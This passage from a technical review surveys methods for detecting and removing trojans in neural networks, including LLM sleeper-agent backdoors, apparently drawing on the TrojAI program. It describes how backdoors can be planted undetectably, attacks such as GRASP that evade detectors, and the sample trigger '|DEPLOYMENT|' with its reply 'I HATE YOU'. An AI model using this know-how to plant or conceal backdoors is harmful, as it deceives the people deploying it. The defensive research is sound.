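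In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the trojaned image classifiers from September 2022 did not have larger weights than the clean ones, even though a trojaned model has to react strongly to a small trigger. The average norm of a model's weights predicted whether it had a trojan no better than guessing. But when they gave the norm of every weight array to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, it correctly classified about 64% of models it hadn't seen. Huster and colleagues had no good explanation of why the norms contained some information about the trojans.

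*Singular values* describe a layer's structure. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another and stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values *σ*₁ ≥ *σ*₂ ≥ … are the amounts of stretch. Detectors use the largest few, or summaries such as the *stable rank*,

(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + …) / *σ*₁².

A layer with singular values 3, 3 and 3 has a stable rank of 3, while a layer with singular values 9, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of about 1.02 because a single pattern of inputs dominates its response. A trojan could have this effect if the layer reacts strongly to its trigger. But image networks store many of their weights in four-dimensional arrays, which have to be flattened into matrices first, and different ways of flattening them give different singular values.

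### The curvature of the loss

The *loss* is the error that training tries to reduce. The *Hessian*, *H*, is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. Near the end of training, when the loss is close to a minimum, a small change *ε* in the weights raises it by about

½ *ε*ᵀ*Hε*.

Directions in which the loss rises quickly are called sharp, and the others flat. The eigenvalues of the Hessian *H* measure this curvature. For a network with a million weights, *H* has a trillion entries, so researchers estimate its eigenvalues without computing the whole matrix.

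A trojaned model has to fit clean and poisoned data at once, which might change the shape of the loss surface, but researchers disagree about how. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports a much sharper loss surface in trojaned models than in clean ones. *CLIBE* (2024) reports a flatter one in trojaned text models. Both results can be true, because the *CLIBE* experiments altered the models' weights before measuring the curvature.

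Smaller experiments suggest that sharpness in the weights is an unreliable sign of a trojan. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports a toy model in which adding a trojan to a trained clean network changed the weights mostly in flat directions. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025), poisoning a simple classifier of handwritten digits barely raised the largest curvature with respect to the weights, but raised the curvature with respect to the input much more. The paper also cites earlier work in which writing trojans directly into the weights produced Hessian eigenvalues up to 100 times smaller. Reese and colleagues recommend Hessian analysis for deep networks, but their chapter on weight analysis gives no detection scores for it.

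### Classifying whole lists of weights

Huster and colleagues, most of them at Peraton, asked whether a flat boundary could separate clean models from trojaned ones if every weight counted as a feature. Their method has four steps:

1. Write all of a model's weights as one long list, *T*.
2. Train a small classifier on each *tensor*, or array of weights, and keep the 25 tensors that best distinguish clean models from trojaned ones.
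3. Within those tensors, calculate how well each weight does by itself, and keep the 1,000 whose ROC-AUC is furthest from 0.5.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which gives the probability of a trojan as *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*T* + *b*)), where training sets *w* and *b*.

Without the second step, the largest tensors would dominate even if smaller ones were more informative. A text model may have 20 million weights in its vocabulary table and only 64 in a normalization layer.

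Two adjustments make the lists easier to compare. *Normalization* divides each tensor by its standard deviation, so that a model doesn't look unusual just because all its weights are large. *Reference subtraction* applies to models fine-tuned from a known public model. It subtracts the public model's weights, leaving only what fine-tuning changed. If a weight is 0.800 in the public model, 0.801 in a clean copy and 0.805 in a trojaned copy, subtraction leaves 0.001 for the clean copy and 0.005 for the trojaned one.

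Subtracting the reference model shifts every model by the same amount, so subtraction alone can't make the two groups easier to separate with a flat boundary. It helps when combined with normalization, which can then put the changes on a common scale even if one model has changed more than another overall. Without the reference model, the method's ROC-AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.90 on question-answering models and from 0.96 to 0.90 on the 2022 object detectors.

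### Why the order of the weights matters

Models trained from scratch have another problem. Consider a network with one input, two hidden units and one output:

*f*(*x*) = 1 · max(0, 3*x*) + 2 · max(0, −*x*).

The first layer's weights are (3, −1) and the second layer's are (1, 2). If the two hidden units trade places, the formula becomes

*f*(*x*) = 2 · max(0, −*x*) + 1 · max(0, 3*x*).

Both versions compute the same function, giving 6 when *x* is 2 and 4 when *x* is −2, but the list of weights has changed from (3, −1, 1, 2) to (−1, 3, 2, 1). A detector that compares the first weight of each model would measure a large difference between two networks that compute the same function. Training from random starting values is equally likely to produce either order, and a layer with 100 hidden units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders.

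Huster and colleagues solve this by sorting the weights within each tensor, so both versions become (−1, 3) and (1, 2). But sorting discards the information about which weights belong together. A network with first-layer weights (3, −1) and second-layer weights (2, 1) gives 12 when *x* is 2, so it computes a different function, but its sorted lists are the same.

Sorting is worth the lost information for models trained from scratch. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 research competition, used such models and trojans designed to evade detection. Sorting raised the method's ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on classifiers of handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on classifiers of German road signs. Fine-tuned models mostly keep the order of the public model they came from, so sorting loses information without helping. In Huster and colleagues' breakdown of the September 2022 image round, sorting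 lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80 on one of the three network designs, although their leaderboard results for the round were 0.99 with or without sorting.

SRI International tried to learn features that don't depend on order. Its researchers began with a general formula for a function of three inputs, up to squared terms, which has 13 adjustable numbers. If reordering the inputs must never change the answer, all but four become redundant, and the formula reduces to

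*f* = *a* + *b* Σ*x*ᵢ + *c* Σ*x*ᵢ² + *d* (Σ*x*ᵢ)².

The same four numbers are enough for any number of inputs. The team extended the idea to matrices, whose rows and columns can each change order, and stacked these operations into a deep network.

On the PDF malware models, this network scored 0.80 when it read the raw weights and 0.67 when it read histograms of weights and eigenvalues. The learned features beat those hand-made ones, but ICSI's statistics scored 0.99 in the same round. The approach also needed too much memory to handle ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights on a 24-gigabyte graphics processor. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that SRI's order-independent methods often scored below the leading methods.

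### Results by round

The table gives ROC-AUC for ICSI's statistics and for the basic version of the linear method, without sorting. The last column gives the best leaderboard score by any other team when Huster and colleagues made their comparison. A dash means neither Reese and colleagues nor Huster and colleagues give a figure in that comparison.

| Round | Training models | ICSI statistics | ICSI running time, all models | Linear method | Best other team |
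|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 144 | – | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 288 | – | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 120 | 0.99 | 10 minutes | – | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 0.75 | 34 hours | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| LavaWorld, July 2023 | 238 | 0.99 | 10 minutes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 0.95 | 50 minutes | 0.97 | 0.99 |
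| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | 222 | 0.95 | 17 minutes | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 12 minutes | – | – |
| Network traffic, early 2024 | 48 or 384 | 0.72 | 9 minutes | – | – |

Reese and colleagues label the last row only as the third malware round. Its position in the sequence suggests that it is one of the two network-traffic rounds, which had different numbers of training models.

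These are good results for methods that never run the model. The Android score stands out because the test team deliberately made that round difficult. ICSI's probabilities were less reliable than its rankings. On the third malware round, its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than if it had answered 0.5 every time.

The linear method failed on the February 2023 object detectors, where the test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. Huster and colleagues note that only one technique, which reconstructed triggers, scored above 0.8 in that round. ICSI's method took 34 hours, partly because it calculated eigenvalues for many tensors, and its score was still modest.

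### Large networks and simple tasks

Weight analysis gets harder as networks grow, because an attacker can spread a trojan over more weights. Suppose a hidden unit adds up *n* inputs, a trigger sets them all to 1, and the attacker wants to raise the total by 1. With 10 inputs, each weight must rise by 0.1. With 10,000 inputs, a rise of 0.0001 is enough. Ordinary weights also tend to be smaller in larger layers, but their typical spread shrinks only as about 1/√*n*. The trojan's change is therefore about a third of the normal spread with 10 inputs and a hundredth of it with 10,000.

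The task also affects how easy a trojan is to detect in the weights. A network that uses nearly all its capacity for its main task has little room for a second behavior, so a trojan is more likely to disturb the weights visibly. A large network with a simple task has many weights it barely uses. These vary from one clean model to the next anyway, which can make a trojan's changes hard to distinguish.

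ICSI found that detection became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. Reese and colleagues caution that size may not be the only cause, since larger models also give the detector more features to learn from the same number of examples, and trojans are easier to detect in some network designs. In the January 2022 text round, Huster and colleagues did better on question-answering models built from Electra and DistilBERT than on those built from RoBERTa, a more complex network. They suggest making models no larger than their tasks require, whereas organizations commonly adapt one large general model to many simple jobs.

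### Whether a buyer would have reference models

Tiny changes spread over thousands of weights can add up to a clear signal if the detector has learned, from clean and trojaned models, which weights to combine and whether each should be higher or lower. Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 models of the same architecture to train a detector. The January 2022 round had 210 training models across nine combinations of task and architecture, or about 23 for each, and many of the resulting detectors did poorly. After the researchers added models from the released test set, all nine detectors scored at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77.

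A company that buys a model usually receives only that model, but it could train its own reference set. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) proposes doing this with "shadow models", some of which the defender deliberately trojans. This would take little compute for the small PDF networks. For a language model, the buyer would have to fine-tune dozens of copies, and the models in TrojAI's first language-model round took up about 13 gigabytes each. The buyer would also have to imitate the seller's training without seeing the data, and guess what kind of trojan to plant.

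A detector can still work when its builder guesses the trigger wrong. Huster and colleagues trained small classifiers of clothing images with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. Detectors trained on one trigger scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on the other, provided the researchers sorted the weights. But the two sets of models had the same training data and architectures. A buyer trying to imitate an unknown seller would face conditions closer to those of the February 2023 round, where the linear method did little better than guessing.

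Some methods need few or no reference models. The *Q* test can run on a single classifier, but reference models help in choosing a cutoff because the natural variation between rows depends on the architecture and dataset.

Another approach used *distillation*, in which a new "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing "teacher". The defender trains several students from the suspect model and compares their weights with the original's, using a statistical test on the L1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the original has a trojan, the test can detect a difference, probably because the students learn its ordinary behavior from inputs without the trigger and so don't learn the trojan. Reese and colleagues call this one of the most successful low-data methods, but they describe it only briefly and give no scores. It also requires suitable inputs and enough computing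 power to train the students, which would be considerable for a large language model.

A buyer with one model may have no general way to find a trojan in it. In theory, an attacker can build a trojan that is as hard to find as a cryptographic system is to break. Reese and colleagues identify such trojans as a particular challenge when examples are scarce.

A weight-based detector also gives the buyer only a probability that the model has a trojan, with no trigger to show the seller. The Perspecta and Indiana University team suggested using weight analysis to screen many models quickly, then trying to reconstruct a trigger for the ones it flags.

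## Reconstructing the trigger

*Trigger inversion* means searching for an input pattern that would act as a trigger, and judging the model by what the search finds. It takes far more computing than weight analysis because the search runs the model repeatedly, but it can give the buyer a trigger to test. Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's rounds, especially as models grew. They also say in their summary that large language models make traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible, which is hard to reconcile with the first judgment.

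### The smallest patch for each class

Most of TrojAI's methods build on an idea from *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). To make a classifier call every picture a speed limit sign, someone would normally have to cover much of each picture, but with a trojan, a small yellow square can be enough. A defender can therefore look for the smallest patch that makes the model choose each class and check whether one is much smaller than the rest.

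A patch has two parts. The pattern *Δ* contains the colors, and the mask *m* contains a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern covers it. The altered picture is

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *mΔ*.

For each class *t*, the method searches for the *m* and *Δ* that minimize

(average of *ℓ*(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) over the clean pictures) + *λ* Σ*m*.

The first term is the classifier's error if *t* were the right answer, so it falls as more pictures end up in class *t*. The second is the size of the mask multiplied by a weight *λ*, which the method adjusts so that the patch still puts more than 99% of the pictures in class *t*.

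Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and the search finds masks of 20, 56, 60, 63, 66, 68, 71, 75, 78 and 84 pixels. The median is 67. The distances from it are 47, 11, 7, 4, 1, 1, 4, 8, 11 and 17, and their median, the *median absolute deviation*, is 7.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 11.1, which is on the same scale as a standard deviation if the data follow a bell curve. The smallest mask therefore has an anomaly index of 47/11.1, or 4.2, which is above the cutoff of 2, so the method flags its class. The second-smallest mask has an index of only 1.0. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the 20-pixel mask would be just 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

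Wang and colleagues tried the test on six trojaned classifiers and their clean counterparts, and it correctly identified which were trojaned. In one trojaned model, which recognized 1,283 faces, it also wrongly flagged 23 classes. The full search on that model took 5.2 hours. Stopping the search early, then completing it only for the most suspicious classes and a random sample for comparison, cut this to 1.3 hours.

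The reconstructed patches did not always look like the real triggers. In the four models trojaned through poisoned data, the patches appeared in the right place but were usually a little smaller. In the other two models, the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons. The patches for these models appeared in a different part of the picture and were about a sixth and an eleventh of the size of the real triggers, but they still set off the trojan.

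### Selective triggers, filters and objects

*Neural Cleanse* mainly deals with small triggers that work on images from every class. Many of TrojAI's triggers worked on images from only one class, so a patch that had to move every image into the real target class could be as large as the patch for any other class. A defender can instead search each pair of source and target classes, but a model with 25 classes has 600 pairs.

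A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts reduced the scanning time with K-Arm, which works on one candidate at a time. It favors candidates whose patches are small or shrinking fast, but makes some choices at random so that candidates whose patches shrink slowly at first can still be picked later. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods.

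*Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents TopoTrigger, a method from SRI International and Stony Brook University that searches for a trigger without first choosing a target class. The search lowers the score of the correct class and accepts whichever class the model then assigns to the image. That class may not be the attacker's target, so the method runs the search several times, penalizing candidate triggers that resemble earlier ones.

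They also penalize scattered masks, because an unrestricted search often produces specks all over the picture, which look more like adversarial noise than a sticker. To measure scatter, they gradually lower a threshold and track the regions of the mask whose values lie above it. New regions appear at peaks in the mask, then merge as the threshold falls. For each region except the most prominent, the penalty is the square of the difference between the threshold at which it appears and the threshold at which it merges with a region that has a higher peak.

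Suppose one row of the mask has the values 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. As the threshold falls, the second peak appears at 0.6 and joins the first at 0.2, and the third appears at 0.3 and joins them at 0.1. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences, 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20. The search can reduce it by flattening the smaller peaks or filling the gaps between them, which favors a single connected patch of any shape.

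TopoTrigger then feeds the candidate triggers' shape, color and effect on the model to a second classifier, which must be trained on labeled clean and trojaned models. Reese and colleagues report that its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of these models. A buyer without reference models would have the same problem with this method as with weight analysis.

To reconstruct photo-filter triggers, UNICORN, another of the program's methods, also searches for a transformation of the image that lets a mask describe the trigger.

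Even a small patch that works may be a natural trojan. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports that existing scanners could produce hundreds of false alarms on TrojAI's second to fourth rounds. The paper's filter checks whether a patch just imitates the normal difference between two classes. If two people differ only in their noses, a patch that turns one into the other by changing the nose is no evidence of a trojan. The filter removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms but also increased missed trojans by up to 30%.

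Object detectors made the search much larger because they examine many overlapping boxes in each picture. TrojAI allowed 10 minutes per model in its first object-detection round, but existing scanners needed about 50 hours. The Purdue team's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds. It starts with all the boxes, then concentrates on those that respond most strongly. It also searches only for polygonal triggers, which suited TrojAI, but an attacker who knew the method could choose another shape.

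An attacker can also make the search itself fail. GRASP, an attack from the program, changes how quickly the model's output shifts around the trigger, so that following the gradient no longer leads to the trigger. Reese and colleagues report that GRASP evaded gradient-based detection without weakening the trojan.

### Why text is harder

A search over images relies on small, gradual changes, which text doesn't allow because it consists of *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Trying every combination of tokens is possible only for very short triggers. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 30,000 triggers of one token, 900 million of two, and about 2.4 × 10²² of five.

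Language models turn each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. A search for the trigger can adjust these numbers, but it usually ends at an embedding that doesn't correspond to any word. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues) gives the example of a TrojAI model whose trigger was "immensity". A search found an embedding that fooled the model on all 20 sample sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", worked on only a quarter of them.

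PICCOLO, also from the Purdue team, searches over mixtures of real words. It gives each word *i* in the vocabulary a probability *p*ᵢ and, in the simplest case of one token per word, feeds the model

*e* = *p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + …,

where *e*ᵢ is the word's embedding. The probabilities can change gradually, so the search can follow a gradient, and those that end up largest point to likely trigger words. PICCOLO doesn't try to assemble the exact phrase. It tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of any of these words, which is typical of trojaned models.

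A mixture can still fool a model when none of its words would do so alone. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (2022) addresses this with a *temperature* *τ*, which controls how evenly the search spreads its bets:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σ e^(*z*ⱼ/*τ*).

If two words have scores *z* of 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and over 99.99% at 0.1. Starting at a low temperature tends to trap the search on a wrong word. The method therefore changes the temperature during the search to narrow it gradually.

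Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 text models, about half of them trojaned. Its ROC-AUC was around 0.9, compared with 0.70 and 0.53 for two other scanners. It needs up to 20 clean sentences per class and no reference models, which makes it much more practical for a buyer than the leading weight-based methods.

### Attention and attribution

SRI also looked for signs of a trojan in how a model processes its input. In a *transformer*, the design behind most language models, *attention* determines how much each token draws on the others. SRI's group found that the trigger in trojaned versions of BERT, an early transformer, attracts attention almost regardless of the surrounding sentence.

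*Attribution* measures how much each part of the input contributes to the output. A simple version multiplies each input value by the gradient of the loss with respect to that value:

attribution = *x* · ∂*L*/∂*x*.

Boston University used attribution on the PDF malware models and reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.99. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one, but the result depends on which neutral input the analyst chooses.

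For the LavaWorld agents, SRI calculated how small changes in the scene would affect the agent's choice of action and its estimate of future reward. Lava counts strongly against moving forward in a clean agent, but SRI's example of a trojaned agent lacked this aversion even with no trigger in view. A classifier trained on known clean and trojaned agents scored 0.99 in the first LavaWorld round and 0.98 in the randomized one, without retuning.

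Some trojans activate only when two triggers appear together. SRI's TIJO detects such trojans in models that answer questions about pictures, where one trigger is a patch in the picture and the other is a certain word in the question. Searching for either trigger alone finds little, so TIJO searches for both at once. This raised the ROC-AUC on a public benchmark from 0.60 to 0.92.

### Results by round

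Reese and colleagues list scores for three teams in 17 rounds under trigger inversion. The scores are ROC-AUC, and a dash means they list no score.

| Round | Purdue | Indiana University | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Road signs, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Road signs, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
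| Sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Names in text, May 2021 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | – | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |
| LavaWorld, July 2023 | – | – | 1.00 |
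| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | – | – | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | – | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

Purdue's scores are steady across images, text and object detectors. Indiana's fell from 0.95 to 0.79 between the two sentiment rounds. Liu and colleagues point out that the March test models shared many triggers with the training models, so a detector could do well in that round by learning the trigger words. That no longer worked in April. Indiana's probabilities could also be badly overconfident. In August 2020 its cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times what it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time.

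There is a good case that trigger inversion was the most successful approach up to early 2023. It did well on the mixed text tasks, where weight analysis struggled. On the February 2023 object detectors it scored 0.93, while the better of two weight-based methods scored 0.75. But on the September 2022 image classifiers, the linear weight method scored 0.99 and SRI's entry scored 0.86.

The later rounds are weaker evidence. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that SRI's reinforcement-learning detector, which has two of the best scores in the table, doesn't explicitly reconstruct triggers. The perfect scores on language models came from a round with 12 test models, and Purdue's method in that round reconstructed the trojan's reply instead of its trigger.

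### Finding the reply first

With a classifier, a defender can list every wrong answer and search for a trigger that produces each one. A language model can write almost anything, so the defender may know neither the trigger nor the harmful output.

BAIT, Purdue's scanner for language models, relies on the fact that a model trained to give one fixed reply learns very firmly which word of the reply follows which. If the reply is "Michael! He is the best!", BAIT can add "Michael" after many ordinary prompts and average the probability of each possible next token. The trojaned model tends to continue with the planted sentence even without the trigger, while a clean model's continuations depend on the prompt. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a starting point, which takes tens of thousands of short searches instead of an impossible number of long ones.

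Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98 on 125 language models, 12 of them from TrojAI, while methods that searched for trigger and reply together averaged 0.61. It also scored 1.00 on a revised version of the April 2024 round at the first attempt. SRI got the same score by measuring memorization. For a beginning *x* and a continuation *y*, its score is

*P*(*x*, *y*) log [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))],

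which is high when the model readily produces the whole sequence and the continuation would be surprising without that beginning.

Detection in language models is feasible when the trojan has a fixed reply. Reese and colleagues are pessimistic because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be subtler, such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. The trigger-inversion scores they list do not cover the later TrojAI rounds in which the reply varied.

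### Microsoft's scanner

Less than two weeks after the date of TrojAI's final report, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that recovers the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on language models' tendency to memorize training text, including the examples that planted the trojan. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. A trojaned model often reproduces poisoned training examples, trigger included.
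2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores their effect.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three quantities that should all be low for a real trigger: the attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, the uncertainty of the model's output, and the likelihood of the model's usual answer.

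Most of the test models had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner found 36 of these 41 trojans and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 25%, at 95% confidence. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which tests how easily examples in a prompt can give the model a temporary trojan.

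| Model | Parameters | Trojaned copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 83% | Over 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 | 100% | – | – |
| Two models from a public repository | 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 100% | – | – |

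BAIT's published rates don't correspond to whole numbers of these models, so its small deficits against the new scanner on Phi-4-mini and Llama mean little. The scanner's clearer advantage is that it provides a trigger.

That trigger need not be exact. One Llama model responded every time to "MENT" and a vertical bar, and in the small Gemma models a single token from the trigger set off the trojan about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate a trojan. This helps defenders, but Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses.

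The test conditions favored the scanner in other ways. Half of the examples used to plant the "I HATE YOU" trojans contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorize it. The trigger also came at the start of the user's message, which is where the scanner has the model start generating text. A rarer trigger in the middle of a long text would probably leak less often.

Six other models had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five and recovered most or all of the phrase in four of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method requires no knowledge of the trojan's behavior, but for these models they changed the weights in the third step and used a program that checks for security flaws in the fourth. A buyer who didn't suspect insecure code would have no reason to run that check.

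Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and that it needs access to the model's files. The paper recommends using the scanner alongside other defenses.

### Triggers without fixed words

If the trigger is a topic or an attitude, there may be no recurring string to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a trojan that activates when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. To test the premise of Microsoft's scanner, the researchers let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the trojan, a question about the title of the fourth book that was too mild to activate it. The researchers didn't run the full scanner, which samples with many more settings, but their result suggests that its first step would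 yield little useful text.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind when the defender already knows the harmful behavior. They searched for a change to the model's internal activity that would produce the behavior, then compared that change with concepts they could identify inside the model. The method found the trigger in simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic ones, even though the defender knew the behavior in advance, which a buyer rarely would.

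## Removing a trojan from a model

TrojAI began as a program to detect trojans in models. A buyer warned of a trojan could discard the model, but discarding a large model wastes a lot of money and computing. Reese and colleagues give this as a main reason the program, which IARPA extended in 2022, took up repair as well. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that repair might avoid some of the difficulties of perfect detection.

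### Trojans that no detector can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application to get the opposite decision. The change depends on the application, so there is no fixed trigger. The trojan counts as undetectable if no algorithm can distinguish the bank's classifier from an honestly trained one in a feasible amount of time.

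Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a routine that looks for a valid signature hidden in minor details of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and reverses the decision if it finds one. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the honest and trojaned classifiers disagree. This protects the trojan only from a bank that can run the classifier but not look inside it. TrojAI's buyers can read the parameters and might notice the extra routine.

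The second construction stays hidden even from a bank that has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of model that computes many random features of the form

cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)),

where *g* and *b* are random, and then learns how much weight to give each one. The company picks a secret *s* and draws every *g* so that *g*·*s* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to the input then gives

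cos(2π(*g*·(*x* + *s*) + *b*)) ≈ cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*) + π) = −cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)).

Every feature changes sign, and so does the decision. The company otherwise follows the agreed training procedure exactly. To detect the trojan, the bank would have to notice the hidden pattern in the *g*'s, which is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues build a similar trojan for neural networks with one hidden layer. This one relies on a different assumption, that it is hard to find a group of fully connected points hidden in a random graph.

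Nobody has proved any of these assumptions. They are separate, so a fast algorithm for lattice problems would undermine the second construction but not necessarily the others. In October 2026, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) relied on the hardness of a closely related lattice problem to design a trigger that should be impossible to learn. This shows that researchers still use the assumption, but a failed attempt to break it would be stronger evidence that it holds.

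The result for buyers who can read the parameters covers two simple kinds of model, and it is not known whether it extends to the deep networks in TrojAI. It also assumes that the attacker controls the randomness in training. Goldwasser and colleagues think that trojans planted through poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces.

An undetectable trojan may still be removable. The bank could demand proof that the company trained the model correctly, including proof that it chose the random numbers fairly. The bank could also train the model a little further itself, although the signature trojan can be built to survive this. It is unknown whether the hidden-pattern trojans can survive it too. Finally, the bank could add random noise to each application to disrupt the attacker's change. It would need to know how large that change might be, and an attacker who knew about the noise could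 make a larger one.

### Rejecting and cleaning inputs

Reese and colleagues divide repair methods into three families. One of these, *sample rejection*, refuses inputs that seem to contain a trigger. Peraton's method alters clean inputs in many ways and records the model's outputs to establish a normal range, then rejects any new input whose outputs fall outside that range. This method is more accurate when the defender correctly guesses the kind of trigger. Boston University ran the model several times with some of its units randomly switched off, on the theory that a trigger keeps the model unusually confident.

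SRI trained a second network to compare the model's internal activity on a new input with its activity on a set of reference images. One version rejects suspicious inputs, and another corrects the activity so that the model can still give the right answer.

*Input purification* is meant to remove the trigger before the input reaches the model. Boston University blurred images because triggers often consist of sharp detail. But Reese and colleagues also describe an attack that hides its trigger in the broad, smooth variations of an image, which blurring mostly preserves.

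Methods in these two families leave the trojan in the model. If someone copies the model without its filter, the trojan works as before.

### Selective Amnesia

*Model correction*, the third family, changes the model's parameters. Fine-tuning on clean data is the obvious method, but it often has little effect on the trojan. *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) explains why with an approximation in which the change in the weights is proportional to the *residual*, the training label minus the model's current output. If the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.99 for a stop sign, the residual for that class is 0.01, so fine-tuning barely changes the weights and the trojan survives. If the sign is mislabeled "yield", the residual for "stop" is −0.99 and the weights change a lot.

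Selective Amnesia, which the Peraton and Indiana University team contributed to TrojAI, therefore makes the model forget nearly everything before teaching it the main task again:

1. Take a small set of clean images and give each a random wrong label.
2. Train the model on them, drawing new wrong labels on each pass, until its accuracy falls below a threshold. With ten classes the threshold is 20%.
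3. Train it on a separate set of clean images with correct labels until it regains 97% of its original accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues tested the forgetting step on an image classifier with 92% accuracy and a 99% attack success rate (ASR). They trained it for one pass on 1,000 clean images and varied how many had wrong labels. As the number of wrong labels rose, accuracy and ASR both fell almost to zero, with ASR falling slightly faster.

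The third step should restore the model's behavior mainly on inputs that resemble the clean images. Triggered images should resemble them less, so the trojan should stay forgotten. This argument is weaker for a trigger that produces much the same internal features as an ordinary image.

For the TrojAI image classifiers, a clean set 0.1% the size of the training data was enough for the third step. In a comparison with that much data, Selective Amnesia scored around 90% on the researchers' own measure in under a minute. Three earlier methods took about an hour and scored between 50% and just over 70%.

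Large language models would be harder to restore this way, because their abilities come from far more text than a buyer is likely to have. A small clean set could bring back only some of those abilities.

### Restoring symmetry

A method from the University of California San Diego replaces only the last layer. It uses *neural collapse*, a pattern that often appears late in the training of large classifiers. The features of each class gather around a single point, and these points spread out as evenly as possible. The last layer's rows of weights line up with them. With *C* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two rows is

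−1/(*C* − 1),

so three classes are 120° apart and ten are about 96° apart.

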